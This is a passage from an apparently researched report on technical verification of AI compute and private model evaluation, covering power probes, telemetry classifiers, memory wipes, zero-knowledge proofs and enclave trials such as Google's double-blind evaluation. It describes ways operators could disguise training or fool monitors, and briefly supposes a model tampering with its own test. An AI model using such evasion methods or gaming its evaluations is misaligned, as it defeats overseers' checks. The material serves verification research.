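10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

In ordinary training, the machines share an update of roughly this size after every step. If a step takes ten seconds of computing, the limit makes training about 10,000 times slower.

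Developers can avoid much of this delay by communicating less. In methods such as DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their progress, and compression can shrink what they send. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and made them 146 times smaller than at four bytes per parameter. If the same method worked for our trillion-parameter model, each rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update. Training would be about ten times slower, rather than 10,000 times slower.

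The method used to train Covenant-72B might not work so well in a large data centre under a limit on how much data each rack can exchange. Covenant-72B is far smaller than the leading models, and its developers combined about 20 copies, while such a data centre might need thousands. The limit could still be useful alongside other measures, such as wiping each rack's memory at short intervals so that it can't build up progress between exchanges. But the limit would get in the way of honest customers. A rack that generates video or controls a computer by watching its screen has to move far more data than one that answers questions in text, so the verifier would have to raise the limit or ban some legitimate uses.

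### The case for doing without physical access

Fitting and guarding all this equipment would be expensive and intrusive, and some researchers hope to avoid most of it.

One option is to use the accelerators' own security features. A chip with secure boot, which allows only approved firmware to run, could sign a certificate for every job, stating for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. A verifier could read the certificates from anywhere. Baker and colleagues consider this the most precise layer in principle, because with every other layer the verifier has to infer from outside what the chip did. Versions of the necessary features are already common in AI chips.

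They doubt that current chips are secure enough, though. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protection. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use for confidential computing and for verifying that a chip is genuine. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The problem is also worse in verification than in ordinary cloud computing, because the party under suspicion owns the chip and can attack it in private for as long as it likes.

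Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) take a related approach, putting the security in a separate device next to the accelerator. Early versions emphasised a tamper-proof enclosure around the server that would block work that breaks the agreed rules. Later versions focus more on intercepting data between chips. The device could be simpler than an accelerator and its designers could publish the whole design, so both sides would find it easier to examine.

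FlexHEGs would still need a lot of physical work, since someone has to install the devices and test whether the enclosures resist tampering. Unlike a passive tap, they also raise a political problem, because whoever controls the locks could disable another country's machines. Some proposals therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues reported $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly after an announcement in 2025.

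Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for special chips. Such a proof uses mathematics to convince a verifier that a computation gave the claimed result without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights, so the verifier's machines never have to handle the prover's secrets. However, these proofs are slow to generate. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, while the A100 can do the processing itself in a tiny fraction of that time.

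Checking only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the fleet's 200,000 accelerators could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. With 17 billion requests a day, however, that could still mean almost 5 million violations. Each proof would also take about ten times as much computation for a model a hundred times larger.

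Training is harder to prove than answering requests, because a run consists of millions of steps that depend on each other. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. To avoid most of that cost, they propose that the developer commit to its code, data and starting weights before training, and publish fingerprints of intermediate results as training proceeds. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer reruns it on ordinary accelerators and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the fingerprints.

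They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years to design, make and install special verification chips.

These figures need some caution. Most of the overhead comes from forcing the accelerators to give the same result every time, and was measured on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s. For one common way of splitting a large model across chips, the existing settings that guarantee identical results cut network bandwidth by 64% to 89%, so the developer would need new software. The estimate also excludes the overhead of producing the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, and their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters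 for each token, both of which are increasingly important in leading systems.

Their design does not remove the need for physical access either. If all the fingerprints come from the developer, it could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour a mathematical solution and are well aware of the drawbacks of special hardware, therefore want an independent record of the traffic between servers. In the weaker version, this record comes from a network card with signed firmware, which the developer could set up on existing equipment. In the stronger version, the auditor installs a physical tap on the cables. They say that any scheme meant to withstand a well-resourced adversary needs the tap.

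Proofs also share a limitation with signed certificates, in that neither covers a machine that the operator keeps out of the scheme.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Instruments have the same limitation, since a tap records nothing about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden data centres from their study. A scheme is only as strong as the check that is easiest to evade, so excellent equipment in declared buildings could lead a cheat to use an undeclared one instead.

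Baker and colleagues would mainly track chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of accelerators, from manufacture to destruction. This would be easier for new chips than for the millions already sold. Satellite and infrared images could help find large data centres, but would be less useful if the operator built them underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Inspectors could also visit data centres during construction, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites to look for hidden rooms and pipes.

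Spreading a training run across many small sites would defeat some of these methods. Whistleblowers might still report it, because a secret network of sites needs builders, suppliers and technicians. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping the less technical checks even if the instruments work well.

Access to a cooperative cluster does little to help inspectors learn how to find a building whose owner is hiding it. They could use the cluster to practise matching serial numbers against purchase records, and measure how long that takes and how many errors they make.

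### How soon it could work

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on AI development and use in data centres, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. In one version of their scheme, engineers would build simple, single-purpose verification devices and install them in data centres. States would also create a mutually verified data centre, whose machines and software each side has checked, to analyse the evidence without exposing anyone's secrets. It would do the same job as a trusted cluster.

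Harack and colleagues reach this conclusion under difficult conditions. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing needed, and that agreements will have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones.

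There are still good reasons to doubt the forecast by Harack and colleagues. It depends on an effort that governments had not begun at the time, and the research grants that Baker and colleagues list are tiny compared with the cost of a single large data centre. If training can spread across small sites, engineers will have to equip and guard far more buildings. In April 2026, nine months after the forecast, Cankaya and colleagues were still asking for a first hardware demonstration of their device. A state could also buy or copy the equipment, practise defeating it in secret, and then use only the attacks that worked. Harack and colleagues may be right that no scientific breakthrough is necessary, but a great deal of building, testing and negotiating must still be done in a few years.

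The table shows what each check would need. The second column covers carrying out the check on an operator who might cheat, not developing the software, for which a remote login is often enough.

| Check | Is remote login enough? | Equipment or access needed | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun declared work | Only if the verifier can already trust the records | Taps to establish the records, and a protected facility for the reruns | Software prototypes; protected facility only designed |
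| Test a declared model against the rules | Sometimes, if secure hardware shows which model is running | Secure chips or a trusted cluster | Early pilots |
| Fingerprint all outside traffic | No | Taps, splitters, active warden and a guarded building | Detailed design and software simulation; complete device not validated |
| Record traffic between accelerators | No | Taps inside the cluster, perhaps with redesigned parts | Open research problem |
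| Account for total computing from power use | No | Sensors on chips, servers or racks | Design with unsolved problems |
| Limit bandwidth between racks | No | Disconnected cables, speed limiters and later inspections | Proposal; effect on large-scale training uncertain |
| Read signed certificates from accelerators | Largely, if the chips are secure | Built-in chip features and inspections for tampering | Partial versions exist; security doubtful |
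| Lock servers to agreed uses (early FlexHEGs) | No | Tamper-proof enclosures and verification devices | Early research |
| Prove training with zero-knowledge proofs | Not for the stronger version | Auditor's tap, extra storage and new software | Design; proof of concept estimated at 36 months |
| Find undeclared data centres | No | Chip tracking, site inspections, satellite images and human sources | Precedents in nuclear inspection; little developed for AI |

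## What experiments on real accelerators have measured

Several teams have tested parts of these designs on real accelerators, usually on a single chip or server. Some tests needed only a login, so other researchers could repeat them on rented machines. Others needed an instrument attached to a cable or full control of the machine, which cloud customers can rarely get.

### Reading the accelerator's own counters

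Nvidia accelerators report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed through management software called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether such readings can be used to detect training. They recorded nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Most of the machines were in the cloud, where the researchers needed only a login to collect the readings. The runs included ordinary training, inference (using a finished model), scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and 421 attempts to disguise training.

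A classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. If that rate held, a single check of 10,000 accelerators doing no training would flag about 300 of them.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. They tested each of 20 families of disguise on a version of the classifier that had never seen that family. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it fell to 43% for the hardest disguise, which mixed a little training into a lot of inference. That disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Accuracy also depended on the hardware. It stayed above 90% when they trained the classifier on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, but often dropped below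 50% when they trained the classifier on a consumer GPU.

A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the counter readings. The operator could replay readings from a legitimate job while running a hidden one, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect the readings. Their method is better suited to a cloud company monitoring its tenants, who cannot alter the company's software, than to a regulator monitoring the company.

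### Timing an accelerator's answers

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to avoid trusting the counters. A challenger sends the accelerator a puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with something else. They use three kinds of puzzle, each loading a different part of the chip: a brute-force search for a suitable hash, a chain of calculations that must run in order, and a multiplication of very large matrices, the operation that dominates AI work.

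A fourth test checks the accelerator's memory. The challenger fills part of it with random data, then at an unpredictable moment asks for a calculation that reads from scattered places in that data. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model has to fetch it over a slower connection.

The team ran these tests on an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip, and on an H100, with network traffic passing through a virtual machine in Google's cloud. The tests again required only a login. The delays varied with actual use of the chips. On the T4, a small language model slowed the hash puzzle somewhat, and a model with 7 billion parameters slowed it more. On the H100, larger models caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle.

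The memory test gave the clearest result. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when 60 gigabytes of random data was stored outside the accelerator's own memory. The test detected a model with 72 billion parameters because the model was too big to fit in that memory alongside the data.

These results fall well short of a way to measure how much computing a chip does. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay, give no error rates, and describe the measurements as indicators rather than proofs. A late answer shows that the chip was doing other work, but that work could be either permitted inference or training. An operator who controls the software could also pass the puzzles to a spare accelerator. The team has a way to detect answers from a different model of GPU, but not from another GPU of the same model.

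The tests also burden honest operators. Running the puzzles continuously used noticeably more power and slowed the language models on the same chip. The memory test hardly slowed them, but it took up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. A company that serves large models would probably object to giving up that much.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Rounding differences make exact reruns difficult. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different accelerators divide up long sums differently. These small differences grow over many training steps.

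In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (NeurIPS 2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) with the same software, data order and random seed. The models scored between 89.9% and 90.7% and gave noticeably different probabilities for the same image. An auditor who repeated the training on a different type of GPU and just compared the weights would have wrongly accused an honest developer of cheating.

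One solution is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. This removes most differences between the chips' results, but if a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers, one chip may round it up and the other down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near such a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

With the log, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights for the image classifier (23 million parameters) and the language model GPT-2 (117 million). The unoptimised prototype took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal training, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per training step, while saving the weights at each step would take 2.78 gigabytes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so the log could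 probably be much smaller if developers could predict which values would need correcting.

The log also gives a dishonest developer a little freedom to pick rounding choices that lead to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this freedom is too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, since the developer must still use the agreed data and settings. They leave training spread across many machines to future work.

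More recent overhead figures are lower, including the estimate of 2% to 10% by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The AI developers Thinking Machines and DeepSeek reportedly use repeatable software in production. Thinking Machines puts its overhead at 5%, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal. Both claims are self-reported, and the comparison with 2024 is rough because the older method also had to reconcile different types of chip. Still, the lower figures suggest that speed may not be the main obstacle to exact reruns. Anyone who can rent the right accelerators can test this further, because exact repetition requires no instrument.

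### Clamping a probe to the power cable

An external instrument avoids the problem of false counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured one H200 accelerator with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current without cutting the wire. The accelerator was hosted by Amodo, which runs a platform of accelerators with instruments already attached. One research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, can use this platform and add new equipment. Somebody has to fit the probe by hand, but many researchers can then use it.

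Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Always guessing the most common category would have scored about 55%. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current at the end of each training step, because the chip draws less power during the optimiser update, which changes the model's weights.

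The researchers sampled the current about ten million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256. A much cheaper instrument might therefore be enough.

They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The operator split the update into small pieces, slowed the chip down, mixed in decoy inference, or combined decoy inference with LoRA. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for the first three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for LoRA with decoy inference. Adding a rule based on the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule to add no false alarms on their own recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

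Disguised training ran 28% to 69% slower than ordinary training in the four models with reported slowdowns. At 69% slower, a run would take more than three times as long. That delay might deter a company in a close race, but not a government willing to wait.

Kimpson (November 2026) tried a different approach with the same kind of probe and accelerator in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A verifier can't collect examples of every disguise, so Kimpson's software learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. It learned from recordings of an idle chip and of a small model reading prompts and generating answers.

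On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes within the declared inference. The monitor caught all 188, typically within three seconds of the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was active for only about 29 minutes of that time, so a true rate of six false alarms an hour during inference would still be consistent with the result.

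The method's accuracy depends on its reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden run completely. The added training raised no extra alarms, so the verifier would not have noticed it. In a rough check, a reference made in a single session also wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly run known training to confirm that the alarm still works.

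An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm sounded almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, so inspectors would have to find out what the chip had been doing each time.

Kimpson also ran the published classifiers of Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. The version trained on disguised examples labelled every recording of the model reading prompts as training. The other version made this mistake 2.4% of the time, but missed the best-hidden run entirely. These results suggest that 97% accuracy in one study may not carry over to another, even with the same type of accelerator and probe. They are not a fair comparison of the methods, because the two studies used different models and recording settings.

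Working out how much computing took place is harder than identifying the kind of work. These probes sense changes in current, not total power, and miss any power the accelerator draws through its server slot. According to Kimpson, related work shows that a verifier can use power readings to set a much tighter limit on hidden computing if it can also rerun the declared work. Using both methods would therefore be more useful than using either alone.

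### Wiping a machine's memory

A verifier could combine bandwidth limits with regular wipes of memory, meaning anything that stores information, including disks. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments with such wipes on the firm's own hardware, including an H200.

The verifier can't just ask the operator to erase the machine, because the operator might lie. Instead, it makes the operator fill the memory with data that leaves no room for anything else:

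1. The verifier sends a short random number called a seed.
2. From the seed, the operator's machine computes a label for every location in memory and stores it there. Each label is a hash that depends on earlier labels, so the machine cannot compute one without first computing those before it.
3. The verifier asks for the labels at random locations and sets a time limit that is long enough to read a label but too short to recompute it.

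If the answers are correct and on time, the machine almost certainly stored the labels. Amodo assumes that a message takes one millisecond to travel to the machine and back. The processor it tested could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo made each label for ordinary memory take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

The one-millisecond limit also means that the verifier's machine would probably have to be in the same building as the AI hardware. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal could make the round trip only if the machine were within 100 kilometres, and in practice it would have to be much closer.

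The wipe is slow because making it secure requires the machine to compute many intermediate labels that it later discards. For 130 gibibytes of memory, Amodo's first calculation required about 2,000 times as many labels as would fit, and more than 60 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller chunks greatly reduced this. Amodo tested the faster version on its hardware and scaled the result up to one compute tray of a GB200, a larger Nvidia system. It estimates that wiping the tray would take 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes), not counting the disks.

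With the disks, the estimate rises to about 24 hours. Amodo tested a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, at which it would fill in just over four minutes. After about 12 gibibytes the speed collapsed, probably because the drive had used up its fast cache, and filling it took about 95 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would then need:

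15 × 95 minutes = 1,425 minutes, or about 24 hours

This assumes that the machine fills the drives one after another at the same speed. Writing to several at once might be much faster, and Amodo plans to test that. Another option is to keep the disks outside the servers, so they don't need to be wiped at each interval.

Both GB200 figures are therefore projections. The complete wipe that Amodo Design describes was on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and covered more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo also corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

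A wipe always leaves some memory untouched, because the program doing it needs memory to run. Amodo expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped on a large machine, but this is a goal that depends on a stripped-down operating system it has not finished. Drives also contain spare storage that a computer can't normally reach, though an operator might reach it by reprogramming the drive. One rough outside estimate is that this spare storage could exceed 100 terabytes in a full rack. At one byte per parameter, one gibibyte holds about a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model, while 100 terabytes holds a hundred copies.

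A bare-metal customer could measure how fast a server computes these labels. But a full wipe replaces the operating system and overwrites every disk, which a provider might not allow. It would also require finding every component with its own memory, including network switches, and a customer with a login cannot see them all.

### What the experiments leave out

The largest machines in these experiments were the eight-accelerator servers that Rahman and Tajdari used for part of their work. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training that ran on several accelerators at once, so adding chips does not necessarily make training easier to hide. But a leading developer trains on thousands of accelerators across many racks, and none of these teams measured the network that connects them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) covers a whole data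 centre, with one main job running over a background of smaller ones, but its power readings were generated with a mathematical model. The method still needs to be checked against a real building's meter.

The workloads were also much simpler and more regular than those on a commercial cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp ran each job in a continuous loop, and they recorded inference only while the model processed prompts, not while it generated answers. Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters. A commercial operator may serve dozens of models to customers whose demand changes by the hour, and Kimpson's monitor needs a reference recording for every kind of declared work. Nobody knows yet how quickly the work of making those recordings would grow.

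None of these experiments used a network tap, such as the one in the gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues propose. A tap would add information about whether the result of training left the building, which a power probe can't provide even though it may show that a chip was training.

Finally, the same people usually played both the operator and the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari did the most adversarial testing, with five rounds of attack and defence. Kimpson's simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor, and Amodo has not yet reported an attempt to cheat its wipe. Kimpson also assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, although in a real inspection it would spend nearly all its time on the operator's premises, with the operator's staff working next to it.

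## Trials of evaluating a private model without exposing it

A power probe may show that a chip was training a model, but not what the finished model can do. An evaluator has to question the model to find that out, but the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret. Several teams have tried to protect both with a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. In 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its private models this way.

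### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the problem a formal definition. Let *P* be the information that a party wants to keep private, and *R* the information it requires from the other party. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_developer ∩ R_evaluator ≠ ∅ and P_evaluator ∩ R_developer ≠ ∅

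An evaluator may want to know exactly which version of a model she is testing, try a version without safeguards, or examine the weights. She may also want the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which make results more precise. But researchers have used such probabilities to work out undisclosed details of a model's design.

The second overlap is less obvious because a developer rarely needs to read the questions. But it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and watching her work could reveal them. If the questions enter training data, a high score becomes weak evidence of the model's ability. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel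 and changed how they ran. An AI developer could adjust its model's behaviour more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Most outside evaluators reach a private model through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer can read everything they send. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep their data. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether these promises cover external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify them. ARC-AGI's creators therefore tested commercial models on a "semi-private" set of their reasoning puzzles and held back a fully private set. Evaluators can't easily demand better terms, because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

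This is a strong argument that evaluators cannot check developers' promises, but not that developers break them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and rules against logging have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. Google DeepMind is the party being checked, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's trial, documents no breach that would contradict the claim. The report does cite research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. This makes leakage look common, though the questions may have leaked in some other way than through a private evaluation.

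Secrecy also has limits and drawbacks. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. Hiding the questions would prevent this only if the evaluator also limited the number of attempts or reported them all. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but think the independence may be worth it.

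### One evaluation, step by step

Google's trial used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. PySyft builds on structured transparency, an idea from 2020. The owner of a model or dataset decides which computation may use it, under what conditions, and who may see the result, rather than just whether to share it, and technology then enforces the decision.

An enclave protects one customer from the company that runs the machine, but an evaluation has two customers who distrust each other, so PySyft adds a procedure for approving the computation. The party that rents the machine and starts the enclave can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Each side can upload a mock model or a few invented questions so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the real model or questions.

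**Inspecting the code.** Each side submits its code for the other to approve. The developer can hide any parts of its code that contain trade secrets. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which cannot send data out of the machine. Both sides must trust the tool, the list and their own reviewers. In Google's trial, rewriting the Gemini code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluator could not inspect all of it. The evaluator knew this and went ahead, taking part of Google's code on trust.

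For attestation, the machine hashes each layer of software at startup before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Each side supplies a fresh random number for the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each side then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The comparison means little unless an independent party can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hashes.

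The parties must trust the chip maker here, because outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of firmware. They also depend on its signing keys. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone able to certify a key could produce a convincing report without having the chip. She also warns that a report may leave out settings that change how the software behaves, a weakness the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design. In Google's trial, outsiders could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because the build needs private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report.

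The enclave creates an encryption key and includes it in its report, so each side can encrypt files that only that enclave can read. Once the files arrive, the chip encrypts everything in working memory with a temporary key. Both sides must trust the chip to resist attacks by anyone with access to the machine. The evaluator must also trust that the developer has loaded the right model. Even a matching hash would not show that the developer serves that model to its customers.

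**Running the test.** After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it. The chip records hashes of the software at startup, so both sides must trust that no flaw lets an attacker in later. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. Gloria Z's account suggests that this would need extra safeguards, because someone who took over the operating system could alter programs after they were hashed.

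**Releasing the result.** The enclave sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The result could be a single score, which reveals little about the model, or every answer the model produced. In one part of Google's trial, the evaluator's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, so it had to rely on the approved code to limit what the evaluator could do. Encryption does not prevent someone who receives enough answers from beginning to copy the model's behaviour.

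### The trials so far

In 2024 OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher could see the model's full architecture.

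The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Most of that was spent writing and approving the computation, while moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, or about 4%. A real agreement would take far longer because lawyers and security staff would have to approve it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the main goal, since neither side had entrusted a real secret to the enclave.

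*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that is also meant to show customers that they are using the model that was tested. The enclave that runs the test publishes a signed record linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the record. The customer then knows that her answer came from the tested model, but only if the company serves customers from enclaves.

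Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. They compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave. At the listed prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, which matches the cost of the ordinary processors without the enclave.) Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than an unprotected machine with the same number of processor cores. The compressed model got 51.4% right on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version, probably because of the compression.

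Google's 2026 trial was the first of these in which both the model and the test questions were real secrets. Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Gemini model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. These questions covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

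The enclave ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that also encrypts its memory. Google has not disclosed the model's size, but if the whole model was held in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, it had fewer than 40 billion parameters. The technical report gives neither scores nor the number of questions the evaluators asked, so it is evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety.

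The overhead of less than 5% quoted for both OpenMined trials is Nvidia's figure, and neither trial measured it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same eight B200 accelerators with protection switched on and off. With protection on, answering prompts was about 1% to 3% slower with careful settings, but 30% to 40% slower with the standard ones. Training was 10% to 13% slower. Their firm, Confidential.ai, presumably has an interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay with two open models on the type of hardware that Google used, and advises measuring each model separately. These slowdowns don't matter much for an evaluation, which could take 40% longer and still be useful. They matter more to a company that might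 serve all its customers from enclaves.

Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight has about 1,464. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs 1,000 gigabytes, and would fit on one server with room for working data. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and Trask and colleagues describe protected clusters of many servers as the next milestone.

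No one reported trying to steal the secrets in any of the three trials. The trials therefore show that the procedure works when everyone follows it, but not how hard it would be to cheat. Asad and Grunseid likewise assume that the protection works and measure only its overhead. A proper test would assign one team to play a developer trying to recover the questions, another to play an evaluator trying to recover the weights, and a third to play the host, with tools and access to the open server.

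### Cryptography, contracts and neutral hosts

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust a chip maker. But a developer that produces a zero-knowledge proof runs the computation itself, so it normally sees the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that two published auditing schemes of this kind assume the developer can see the whole audit, so the schemes protect only the developer's secrets. Fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, could hide the questions too. Both methods are far slower than an enclave, and Gloria Z reports that researchers generally consider enclaves more practical for private use of AI models. Cryptography alone might be enough for a short test of a small model.

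The second alternative is to evaluate the model on the developer's premises or systems under a contract. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work of roughly this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. AISI published its evaluation within a week.

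Evaluators who work closely with a developer can talk to its engineers, change their approach as they go, and perhaps examine the model's internal workings, none of which an enclave trial has yet offered. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages suits a fixed list of questions, but is awkward for a test in which the model has to use the internet or attack another computer. Close cooperation is probably still the better choice for urgent work on a dangerous new model, but the developer chooses its evaluator and could record the questions. Evaluators could keep their questions secret by taking away a copy of the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form for this purpose.

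Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that watches the whole evaluation and tells each side only what that side needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides must trust the intermediary with their secrets, and the developer has to give up some control. If the intermediary runs an enclave instead, both sides can trust it less, because it should be unable to read the contents of the machine.

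### What a publicly hosted cluster would add

Trask and colleagues say an enclave gives strong protection as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. That assumption is less reassuring in Google's trial, where the same company developed the model, ran the cloud and signed the attestation.

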